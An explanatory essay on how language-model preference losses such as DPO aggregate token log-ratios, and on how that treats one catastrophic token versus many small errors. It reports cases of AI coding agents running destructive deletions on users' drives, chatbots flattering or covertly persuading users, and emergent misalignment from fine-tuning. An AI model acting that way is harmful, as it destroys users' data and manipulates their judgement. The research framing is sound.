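# Summing Before or After the Nonlinearity: How Training Losses Treat One Catastrophic Token and Many Small Errors

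## Log-ratios, preference losses and the two orders of aggregation

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model's behaviour is from what its trainers want, and training adjusts the model in small steps to reduce it. Language models write text in tokens, which are short pieces such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many of the losses that developers use to make these models helpful or safe compare the model with an older, frozen model at every token. They add up these comparisons over a response and apply a curved function, either after the addition or before it.

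A patient asks a medical chatbot how to start on the blood thinner warfarin. A good answer, thirty or forty tokens long, tells them to take one 5 mg tablet at the same time each evening and come in for a blood test next week. If one token changes so that the answer reads 50 mg, the grammar, tone and other instructions are as good as before, but the answer could kill someone. Dropping the "not" from "do not take this with aspirin" does similar damage. A doctor would call either answer a failure. How would either error affect a training loss?

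### From tokens to log-ratios

At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. The loss depends on the meaning of the text only through these probabilities. If the training data contain the correct answer, the fault is a low probability for "5" where "5" belongs, with the missing probability presumably on "50".

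The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$, and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt, which the notation omits. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes the computation as running the text through the model, taking the log-probability of the actual token at each position, and summing these values, excluding the prompt and any padding.

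The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model for comparison, usually a copy of the trained model as it stood before this stage of training. The log-ratio of a token is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

A log-ratio of zero means that training has left the token's probability alone. If the reference model gave "5" a probability of 0.90 and the trained model gives it 0.045, the probability has fallen twentyfold and the log-ratio is about −3.0. If "tablet" has gone from 0.60 to 0.66, its log-ratio is about +0.1. (Some thirty gains of that size would bring the total back to zero.) Adding the log-ratios of a response gives

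$$S(y) = r_1 + \dots + r_T = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

which is exactly the log of how much likelier the whole response has become.

### Preferences and the logistic loss

The curved function comes from an old model of human choice. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every option has a hidden score, and the probability that a person prefers one option to another depends on the gap between their scores. Writing $R(y)$ for the score, or reward, of a response:

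$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which brought the model into deep learning. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. Each clip contains many steps but gets only one verdict, so the paper sums the predicted rewards over the clip before taking the exponential of the total.

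To fit such a model to people's choices, one minimises the negative log of the probability it gave to the choice each person made. That produces the logistic loss:

$$f(x) = -\log \sigma(\beta x) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta x}\big)$$

At $x = 0$ the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. For large positive $x$ the curve flattens out near zero, and for large negative $x$ it approaches a straight line with slope $-\beta$. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve bends. At the common value $\beta = 0.1$, $x$ has to fall to −10 before the exponent reaches 1. For a single token, a log-ratio of −10 would mean a 22,000-fold fall in probability.

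### The DPO loss

The older method of training on preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the reference model. In the notation above, the goal is to maximise the average of

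$$R(y) - \beta\, S(y)$$

over responses that the model itself generates. The average of $S(y)$ over those responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and beta is the price of that distance. The best possible model has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. To see why, rewrite the goal as $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Only the second part depends on the model, and it vanishes exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

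Now solve for the reward. Taking logs gives $R(y) = \beta S(y) + \beta \log Z$, with $S$ computed for the optimal model. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred response $y^w$ and a rejected response $y^l$ to the same prompt. The $Z$ terms cancel, and what remains contains only log-ratios. DPO then treats the model in training as if it were the optimal one and minimises the negative log of the resulting probability, averaged over the dataset:

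$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \sum_{t} r_t^{w} - \sum_{t} r_t^{l} \right] \right)$$

The loss adds the log-ratios over the whole preferred response, subtracts the same sum for the rejected one, and applies the log-sigmoid once.

The DPO loss uses only the total log-ratio of each response. In a small example from Roitman, the prompt asks for an explanation of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The preferred answer, about a pair of magic coins, has a log-probability of −15.3 under the trained model and −16.1 under the reference, so its total log-ratio is 0.8. The rejected answer, a textbook definition, has log-probabilities of −12.8 and −12.5, so its total is −0.3. The difference is 1.1. With beta at 0.1, the sigmoid of 0.11 is 0.527 and the loss is 0.64, slightly below the 0.69 at which training starts. The loss would be the same whether the 0.8 came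 from one token or from all of them. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published with DPO, the token log-probabilities are summed before the loss function runs, and it receives one log-probability per response.

In each sum, the same beta multiplies the log-ratio of every token, as Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. The "5" in a dose therefore gets the same weight as a comma. The researchers also found that 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

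DPO matters here because many developers have adopted it. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and two generations of Tülu among the models trained with DPO or its variants, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes the DPO loss as the foundation of modern preference methods. Other preference losses also apply a curve once, to the difference $x$ between the total log-ratios of two whole responses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) puts several of these losses into one family by allowing other functions in place of $f$. SLiC uses a hinge, $\max(0, 1 - \beta x)$, and IPO uses a square, $(\beta x - 1)^2$.

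### The two orders side by side

Strip away the rejected response for a moment and let $f$ be any function. A step is the unit that gets its own log-ratio, here a token. The two ways of turning $T$ log-ratios into one loss are then:

| Sum-first loss | Step-first loss |
|---|---|
| $f(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T)$ | $f(r_1) + f(r_2) + \dots + f(r_T)$ |

Some losses divide by $T$ to get an average. This changes how length affects the loss but not the order of aggregation, so $f$ of an average still belongs on the left and an average of $f$'s on the right.

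DPO is sum-first, and the rejected response's log-ratios enter the sum with a minus sign. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper on fine-tuning models without eroding their safety training, uses a plain step-first loss. Up to a scaling constant, this loss applies the logistic function to each token's log-ratio separately and adds the results. Step-first losses also exist for preference pairs, but they need a rule for matching the tokens of two different texts. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the tokens at the same position.

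If the response has only one token, both columns reduce to $f(r_1)$. They also agree when $f$ is linear, because with $f(x) = ax$ each equals $a(r_1 + \dots + r_T)$. Adding a constant to $f$ makes the two values differ by a fixed amount for a given response length, which doesn't affect training. The order doesn't matter in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because its cross-entropy loss is the negative sum of the token log-probabilities. Conversely, a continuous function that satisfies $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ for all $a$ and $b$ must be linear, so any bend in $f$, including the kink in a hinge, makes the two orders give different values for some set of log-ratios.

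How far apart they are depends on how much of the bend the log-ratios reach. Near zero the logistic loss is approximately $\log 2 - \beta x/2 + \beta^2 x^2/8$. Substitute this into both columns and the linear parts match. Constants aside, the first difference comes from the squared term: the sum-first loss contains an extra

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4} \sum_{s<t} r_s r_t$$

These are products of the log-ratios of different tokens. The effect of changing one token's probability therefore depends on every token's log-ratio in a sum-first loss, but only on that token's own log-ratio in a step-first loss.

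A small beta shrinks this term. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* similarly observes that its own loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy when beta is small. But whether beta is small enough depends on whether it multiplies one token's log-ratio or the sum over a response. If each of 500 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.1 and beta is 0.1, then $\beta r_t$ is only 0.01, and every token stays on the nearly straight part of the curve. The log-ratios sum to 50, so $\beta S$ is 5, and the sum-first loss is well into the flat part. Comparing the two orders at the same beta is therefore not fully like-for-like.

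### Why the sum usually comes first

The simplest reason is that preference data does not record which token decided the choice. A person who compares two answers about warfarin only marks one of them as better. People could in principle label single steps, but Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that a clip comparison was significantly more helpful. Nguyen and colleagues note that preference labels for language models also apply only to the full response.

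A step-first logistic loss fits such a label less naturally. Summing $-\log \sigma(\beta r_t)$ over the tokens gives the negative log of a product of $T$ probabilities, as if each token had been compared separately and preferred. A single label on the response does not provide these token-level preferences, so anyone using this loss must assume them or get them from another source.

The DPO derivation also leads to the sum of the log-ratios, which is exactly the log of the ratio between two response probabilities. This result doesn't depend on treating the response as a single choice, as the original derivation does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that this treatment leaves the division of credit among tokens implicit. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) started with a separate reward for every token and arrived at the same loss,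 with two sums of log-ratios inside one sigmoid. The sums remain because their Bradley–Terry model still compares whole responses by total reward.

That model of human judgement is open to challenge. *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences between segments of behaviour, objects that most of the literature assumes people compare summed rewards, although experiments show that they also care about where a segment ends. Someone judging an agent that is trying to reach a goal will prefer a clip in which it moves closer to one in which it moves away, even if the average distance is the same. It seems at least as doubtful that a doctor who rejects the 50 mg answer does so by adding up small merits and demerits word by word.

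Summing log-ratios over tokens still allows the model to concentrate a large penalty on one token. Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under mild assumptions, total log-ratios can represent any reward on whole responses, up to a constant for each prompt. This includes a reward that drops sharply because of one wrong dose, so a model trained with DPO can end up with a log-ratio of −20 on "50" and almost no change elsewhere. For a single preference pair, though, the loss is the same if the model gets the same margin by making small changes to the wording around the dose.

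## What counts as a catastrophic token, and the argument for judging each token separately

In the 50 mg dose example, one token ruins an otherwise good response. The case for step-first losses rests on examples like this, but "catastrophic token" can mean three different things in these examples, and only two of them show up in log-ratios.

### Collapsed, boosted and hidden tokens

Suppose the training data contain the correct warfarin answer, and its "5" has the log-ratio of −3.0 from the earlier example. This "5" is a collapsed token, meaning a token in a good response that training has made much less likely.

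The data may also contain the bad answer as the rejected half of a preference pair. If training has raised the probability of "50" from 0.04 to 0.80, its log-ratio is +3.0, which makes it a boosted token. *TLRS-DPO* targets such tokens by computing log-ratios on the rejected response and flagging any token whose log-ratio is far enough above the response's median. In the paper's examples, the flagged tokens include wrong numbers in arithmetic and unsafe advice.

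Collapsed and boosted tokens often occur together because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so any probability "5" loses must go to other tokens. If it goes to "five", the patient isn't harmed even though the log-ratio for "5" is −3.0, because both tokens mean the same thing.

A hidden token has an ordinary log-ratio and a disastrous consequence. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis that Claude gave after the coding agent Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The agent had run this command:

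`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The command deletes everything listed without asking for confirmation. The first three items are project folders, and the last two characters stand for the user's home directory. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) describes a similar accident. A script for clearing out temporary folders put a backslash before a quotation mark where PowerShell, a Windows command language, needs a backtick. The command line interpreted the backslash as the top of the drive and erased everything below it.

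Neither account gives log-ratios, but there is little reason to expect large ones. Many programming languages use a backslash before a quotation mark, so a reference model might well have given that token the same high probability, which would make its log-ratio zero.

### Log-ratios do not measure harm

Sum-first and step-first losses are both symmetric functions of a response's log-ratios: shuffle the log-ratios among the tokens and the loss stays the same. That is enough to rule out finding hidden tokens. Let $F(r_1, \dots, r_T)$ be any smooth symmetric function, and suppose that "50", at position $j$, and a comma, at position $k$, both have a log-ratio of 0.1. Swapping them changes nothing, so

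$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial r_j} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial r_k} \quad \text{whenever } r_j = r_k$$

These derivatives are the tokens' gradient weights, which multiply the update to each token's log-probability. The fatal dose and the comma get the same weight, whatever the shape of $f$. Dropping the symmetry requirement wouldn't be enough to fix this, because if a harmless response and a deadly one have the same list of log-ratios, every function of that list has the same value for both.

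A preference label carries information about harm, but only for the response as a whole. To single out a hidden token, a loss needs a separate weight for each token, as in $\sum_t w_t f(r_t)$, and the weights have to come from knowledge of consequences.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains such weights in reinforcement learning. In one example, a database query is correct except for a `>=` where it needs `>`. The query earns credit for its format and for running without errors, and a penalty for returning the wrong result. Standard methods spread all three evenly over the response, so the credit can outweigh the penalty even on the wrong token. The paper's method instead runs the model over its own response twice, with and without the correct query in the prompt, and puts most of the penalty where the model's predictions change. With a 7-billion-parameter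 model, this modestly raised average accuracy on six sets of database questions, from 71.55% to 73.15%. The method needs a correct query for comparison.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a more direct test. One token in a correct solution is replaced with each of the model's next most probable choices, and the model finishes each version. The token is critical if none of the versions reaches the right answer. The test measures how changing the token affects the final answer, without using a reference model.

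### Rare tokens and rare responses

An error is concentrated if it falls on one or a few tokens of a response, and diffuse if the same total is spread thinly over many. Neither word describes how often the error occurs across responses. Training minimises an average over the dataset,

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss for one response, with either order of aggregation inside it. Suppose that 9,999 responses have a loss of 0.5 and one has a loss of 20, because a step-first loss has caught its bad token. The average rises from 0.500 to about 0.502. A sum-first loss might have missed the bad token altogether, but catching it hardly changes the total that training minimises. Putting more weight on the worst responses is a separate remedy, and it works with either order.

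Rare failures are also hard to capture in the data. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that experts reviewing a sample of a medical model's answers cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures. Severe failures are not always rare, though. On their test, built from doctors' real requests for specialist advice, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

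### Four hard cases

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a crime, the first word of its reply, "Sure" or "I", largely determines the rest of the answer. The log-ratios look informative in this case. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compared a safety-trained model with its base model on answers to harmful questions, and the ten tokens with the largest differences in probability included "I", "'m" and "cannot". If later training makes the model comply, "I" is a collapsed token.

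But "Sure" is harmless in itself and begins many good answers. It is dangerous when it makes a harmful continuation likely, and further training can change that likelihood. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training had lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the paper's own method. The larger reduction gives a model more chance to recover after a bad first word.

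Forty correct lines in a proof do not make up for one wrong sign, so adding up merits seems plainly wrong here. But the wrong sign may not have a large log-ratio. If the reference model makes the same mistake, the sign is a hidden token, and the lines after it may follow correctly from it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows an intermediate case, a pair of responses in which DPO had given nearly uniform log-ratios to all tokens but lower ones to a few errors in the rejected response, including a wrong "13". The model's confidence doesn't reliably identify errors either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can state falsehoods with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly.

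Suppose a flattering, slightly manipulative response has 300 tokens, and training has given each token a log-ratio of 0.05. Each token's probability has risen by only about 5%, but the log-ratios sum to 15, so the whole response has become about three million times more likely. A search for large log-ratios at single tokens would miss this change, but it is obvious from the sum.

Flattery of this kind can do harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were surer afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Raters may well prefer the flattering response, then, and training on their labels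 would push the model towards flattery whether the loss sums before or after the nonlinearity.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less cause for concern. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for one openly persuasive conversation. But 40% of the users never saw the subject mentioned, and the instructions allowed the chatbot to bring it up at most once in a relevant session. The study therefore tested occasional remarks, which are rather different from a tone that runs through every sentence.

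Harm can also be spread over many responses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that sycophancy and manipulation can build up over a conversation in which each reply looks acceptable. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained on number sequences written by another model that had been prompted to be malicious. The trained model gave malicious answers about 30% of the time, though it would be hard to identify any single token in those sequences as catastrophic.

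The warfarin answer gives the right dose but omits the blood test. Nothing in the text is wrong, so no token carries the error. Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), a test of clinical answers from six models, average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six models scored below 0.5 for harm by bad advice. If the training data contain the complete answer, the omission can still appear as a collapsed token where that answer turns to the blood test but the model now puts most of its probability on stopping. If the reference model would have stopped there too, the log-ratio is unremarkable.

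### The argument in five premises

*TLRS-DPO* comes close to the safety argument for step-first losses when it objects that DPO can't precisely locate or suppress the local patterns that make an otherwise acceptable response unsafe. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. In some serious failures, one or a few tokens do the damage.
2. These failures show up as large log-ratio errors at those tokens.
3. A sum-first loss lets gains on other tokens cancel such an error, which is called compensation, and then stops correcting it.
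4. A step-first loss goes on correcting it.
5. Judging tokens separately costs less than it gains.

Therefore, safety training should apply the nonlinearity at each step.

The deleted home directory illustrates premise 1 but doesn't show how common such failures are. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about how the losses affect gradients, so supporting them requires calculus and then experiments. Anyone defending premise 5 has to count the manipulative response as a disadvantage of judging each token separately, along with anything else that a sum handles better.

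Premise 2 is too strong, because it holds more or less by definition for collapsed and boosted tokens but fails for hidden ones. It is more useful to ask how often a token with a large log-ratio matters.

The best evidence for it comes from Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*. They studied a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on fluent but wrong medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For each token in the training answers, they measured the log-ratio, which is how much fine-tuning had raised the token's log-probability relative to the original model. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. They then trained a small new model on the same text but left the 40% of tokens with the largest log-ratios out of the loss. This reduced misaligned answers to non-medical questions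 from 8.6% to 0.4%, whereas leaving out a random 40% reduced them only to 8.0%.

So large log-ratios did pick out tokens that mattered, but not the ones a doctor would have chosen. Few of the top-scoring tokens were medical terms, while words of unwarranted assurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were over-represented. In a second model family, the rarity of those words largely explained their high scores. The result also concerns 40% of the tokens, which is far more than "one or a few". Masud and Parvez ran each condition only once, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

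A large log-ratio can also be a false alarm. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, note that earlier work had found large log-ratios on punctuation and line breaks. They found that log-ratios fluctuate most where the reference model is unsure what comes next, so a large value there may just be noise. They think this is mainly a problem early in training, since the ranking of tokens gradually settles.

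Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, found a worse case when they looked for "safety tokens". They compared a model with a copy whose internal activations they had shifted towards refusing, and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. When the shifted copy wrote the responses, the list contained words of refusal and, a few tokens into the response, reasons such as "illegal" and "harmful". When the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote them, line breaks dominated the list. Training on that list taught the model to insert blank lines instead of refusing, and the success rate of attacks on one test set rose from 1% to 75%.

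How well a log-ratio tracks harm depends on which two models it compares. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) trained one model on correct solutions to maths problems and another on incorrect ones. Comparing their token probabilities on a wrong solution identified the word that led to the wrong answer, which was "owed" in the paper's example. The comparison works because the two models differ in whether they get the answer right. In ordinary preference training, the reference is usually a slightly earlier version of the same model, with most of the same faults. So Premise 2 is reasonable for damage that training has done since then, but much weaker for mistakes that the model already made.

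## How each order scores one large error against many small ones

Suppose the damage does show up in the log-ratios, as it can when recent training has caused it. Take two good ten-token responses, each now about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. In response C (for concentrated), one token has a log-ratio of −10 and the other nine have 0. In response D (for diffuse), all ten tokens have a log-ratio of −1, so each has become about 2.7 times less likely. With beta set to 1, the logistic loss is $f(x) = \log(1 + e^{-x})$.

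The sum-first loss is the same for both. Their log-ratios add up to −10, and $f(-10) = 10.00$. The step-first loss separates them:

$$\text{C:} \quad f(-10) + 9 f(0) = 10.00 + 6.24 = 16.24$$

$$\text{D:} \quad 10 f(-1) = 13.13$$

Each figure includes a baseline unrelated to error. A token with a log-ratio of 0 still contributes $\log 2$, so ten tokens whose probabilities training has not changed contribute 6.93. The excess over that baseline is 9.31 for C and 6.20 for D, so the concentrated error adds 50% more loss than the many small ones.

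Once baselines are subtracted, both orders penalize the catastrophic token in C equally. The sum-first loss has a single baseline of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and subtracting it from 10.00 leaves an excess of 9.31 for both C and D. C has the same excess under the step-first loss because only one token has moved, so the sum is just that token's log-ratio. The orders differ only on D, whose excess is one third smaller under the step-first loss.

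Relative penalties still matter in training, so the discount does shift the emphasis towards concentrated errors. But it also applies to harm that really is diffuse, such as the earlier manipulative response whose 300 tokens had each gained 0.05. A loss that penalises such gains takes the negative of each log-ratio as its input. At beta = 1, the excess for this response is 14.31 sum-first and 7.59 step-first, so applying the nonlinearity to each token separately roughly halves the penalty on the manipulation.

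### Jensen's inequality and majorization

The logistic function is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points: the average of $f$ is at least $f$ of the average. Applied to the log-ratios of a response and multiplied by $T$, it gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(r_t) \;\ge\; T f\!\left(\frac{S}{T}\right)$$

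With $T = 10$ and $S = -10$, the right-hand side is $10 f(-1) = 13.13$, which equals the loss of D. So no other ten-token response with the same total can have a lower step-first loss than D.

Jensen's inequality compares a response only with its perfectly even version. Ranking the cases in between requires a slightly stronger idea, majorization, which economists use when measuring income inequality. As Arnold (2007) explains in *Majorization*, one list of numbers majorizes another if the two have the same sum and the first is more dispersed. The first counts as more dispersed if, for every $k$, the sum of its $k$ lowest entries is no larger than the same sum for the second. For C these sums are −10 for every $k$. For D they are −1, −2, −3 and so on down to −10, so C majorizes D.

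A more intuitive way to get from C to D is through Robin Hood transfers, in which a rich person gives some money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. Here the transfers move error instead of money. Moving one unit from the worst token in C to an untouched token changes their values from −10 and 0 to −9 and −1. The total is the same, but the step-first loss falls by 0.38. Nine such transfers turn C into D, and each one lowers the loss, though the last lowers it by only 0.19.

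A Schur-convex function never decreases when its inputs become more dispersed in this sense. Arnold's simplest example is a sum $\sum_t h(x_t)$ with $h$ convex, which is the form of a step-first loss. So any step-first loss with a convex $f$ stays the same or increases when the same total error is concentrated on fewer tokens.

The rule doesn't rank every pair of responses. Suppose one response has log-ratios of −6, −2 and −2, another has two of −5, and the remaining tokens in both are at 0. The first has the worst single token, but the two worst tokens in the second sum to −10, compared with −8 in the first, so neither response majorizes the other. Under the logistic loss, their excesses are 8.18 and 8.63, so the response with two −5s scores worse. With the exponential function $e^{-x}$ instead, the excesses are about 415 and 295, and the response with the −6 scores worse. Whether one catastrophic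 token matters more than several bad ones therefore depends on the particular curve as well as the order of aggregation.

If every log-ratio is zero or negative, C gives the highest step-first loss of any way to reach a total of −10 in ten tokens. If tokens can also gain probability, the same total can come from one token at −20 and another at +10. The sum-first excess is still 9.31, but the step-first excess is 18.61. If instead one token stays at −10 and the other nine each gain about 1.11, the total returns to zero. The sum-first excess is then 0, while the step-first excess is 5.63. The step-first excess can be larger than the sum-first excess only when some tokens gain probability, as in these two examples.

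### How beta changes the gap

At the more common beta of 0.1, the step-first excesses shrink to 0.620 for C and 0.512 for D. The gap between them falls from 50% to 21%, and at beta = 0.01 it is 2%.

The squared term in the earlier expansion of the logistic loss accounts for this. Leaving out the baselines, the two losses are approximately

$$\text{step-first:} \quad -\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_t r_t + \frac{\beta^2}{8} \sum_t r_t^2$$

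$$\text{sum-first:} \quad -\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_t r_t + \frac{\beta^2}{8} \Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)^2$$

At beta = 0.1, the first term contributes 0.5 to every figure in the example. The squares of the log-ratios add up to 100 for C and 10 for D, so the second term adds 0.125 and 0.0125 to the step-first loss. Together, the two terms predict excesses of 0.625 for C and 0.5125 for D, very close to the exact values. The sum-first loss uses the square of the sum, which is 100 for both C and D. The first term is proportional to beta and the second to beta squared, so as beta shrinks, the difference between C and D becomes negligible relative to the first term.

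Tang and colleagues use the same expansion for whole-response preference losses, and they interpret the second term as regularisation that pulls the model back towards the reference model. On that reading, the two orders differ in how they measure movement from the reference. If one token has a log-ratio of −5 and another +5, the two cancel in the sum-first loss, which adds no penalty. The step-first loss penalises each token for its own distance from the reference, in either direction, so it adds 0.0625 at beta = 0.1. This holds only while the expansion is a good approximation. At beta = 1, it would give an excess of 17.5 for C, nearly twice the true 9.31.

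A log-ratio of −10 is also an extreme case. The "5" in the warfarin dose had a log-ratio of about −3.0. At beta = 0.1, a step-first loss penalizes that error only 7% more than ten tokens at −0.3 each. Switching to a step-first loss to protect dosages therefore changes rather little about how the loss compares these two kinds of error if beta stays where it was for a single token.

Raising beta widens the gap between C and D only up to a point. The gap peaks at about 54% near beta = 0.6, then shrinks to 7% at beta = 10, because by that point even a log-ratio of −1 is far out on the nearly straight part of the curve, where ten small errors add about as much to the loss as one large one. With this function, a concentrated error can never add more than twice as much as the same total spread thinly, whatever the response length or beta. This is because the slope of the logistic function lies between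 $-\beta/2$ and $-\beta$ for negative inputs, so if no token has gained, the excess must lie between $\beta|S|/2$ and $\beta|S|$.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the DPO loss depends on beta and the log-ratio margin only through their product, so loss values at different betas are not comparable. The fall in C's excess from 9.31 to 0.620 therefore does not by itself mean that the error has become fifteen times less important, and the percentage gap is safer to compare. Beta also scales the updates. When Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter model at a fixed learning rate, very small betas left it close to the reference model, although a small beta is supposed to permit more movement. The model moved furthest at a beta of 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01.

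To keep the loss from vanishing as beta goes to zero, Kruzhilov subtracts the baseline and divides by beta. The loss then approaches a linear function of the margin. The same rescaling would keep a step-first loss from shrinking, but it wouldn't restore the difference between C and D, because the order of aggregation doesn't matter when the loss is linear.

### Convex and saturating functions

The logistic function is a fairly gentle choice. The family of preference losses that Tang and colleagues describe includes several others, and nothing prevents applying them to each token. Doing so for C and D at beta = 1, and subtracting the baseline, gives these excesses:

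| Function applied to each log-ratio | C: one −10 | D: ten −1s |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, $\max(0, 1-x)$ | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-x})$ | 9.31 | 6.20 |
| Squared, $(x-1)^2$ | 120 | 30 |
| Exponential, $e^{-x}$ | 22,025 | 17.2 |
| Savage, $1/(1+e^{x})^2$ | 0.75 | 2.84 |

The hinge is convex, but it bends only at $x = 1$. Every log-ratio in the example lies on the straight part to the left of that point, so applying the hinge at each step doesn't change how C compares with D. The squared function gives C four times the loss of D, and the exponential gives C more than a thousand times the loss of D.

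The Savage loss reverses the ranking because it saturates. However bad a token gets, its loss never exceeds 1, which is only 0.75 above the loss at zero. Moving the catastrophic token from −10 to −20 would make it another 22,000 times less likely but add less than 0.0001 to the loss. Ten tokens at −1 are still on the rising part of the curve, so together they add almost four times as much to the loss as the catastrophic token.

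The Savage loss is convex only for $x$ above about −0.69, although Tang and colleagues list it among convex functions. It is bounded, and a bounded function cannot be convex over the whole line unless it is constant. Below −0.69 the loss is concave, so Jensen's inequality reverses when all the log-ratios lie in that region, and concentrating a given total gives a lower loss than spreading it out. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the curvature of $f$ over the range of the log-ratios. Clipping, the standard safeguard in reinforcement learning, can also make a function flat at the extremes.

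This is not necessarily a defect. Tang and colleagues mention that the Savage loss has proved robust to outliers, and the same property makes it give little weight to a catastrophic token. In ordinary classification an extreme example is often mislabelled, so it makes sense to limit its influence. The same reasoning applies to large log-ratios on line breaks and punctuation. With the exponential loss, a single noisy token at −10 would outweigh everything else in the response.

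A steep convex function makes sense if large log-ratios mark real damage, and a saturating one makes sense if they are mostly noise. The logistic function falls between the two, since its penalty for a very bad token keeps growing but only in proportion to the log-ratio. Moving the nonlinearity inside the sum doesn't settle which assumption is right. When the sum comes first, C and D tie for every choice of $f$.

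### Averaging before the nonlinearity

Some preference losses divide the sum by the length of the response before applying the curve. This mean-first loss is

$$f\!\left(\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_T}{T}\right)$$

For responses of equal length, averaging before the nonlinearity ignores how the error is distributed, as any sum-first loss does. C and D both have a mean of −1, so both have an excess of 0.62 at beta = 1. But averaging makes a single error count for less in a longer response. If the −10 is in a response of 100 tokens and the other 99 are at 0, the mean is −0.1 and the excess falls to 0.05, whereas the excesses of the plain sum-first and step-first losses would still be 9.31.

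Averaging after the nonlinearity also dilutes the error, but less. Dividing the step-first excess of 9.31 by 100 gives 0.093, nearly twice the mean-first figure. This average still differs between a concentrated error and a diffuse one.

*SimPO* (2024), which introduced a preference loss without a reference model, divides by length for a different reason, scoring each response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Longer texts tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so when the preferred response is the longer one, a loss based on totals pushes the model to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank it first. Removing the division led to longer but worse responses. The argument is probably weaker for log-ratios, which start at zero regardless of length, but developers divide those as well.

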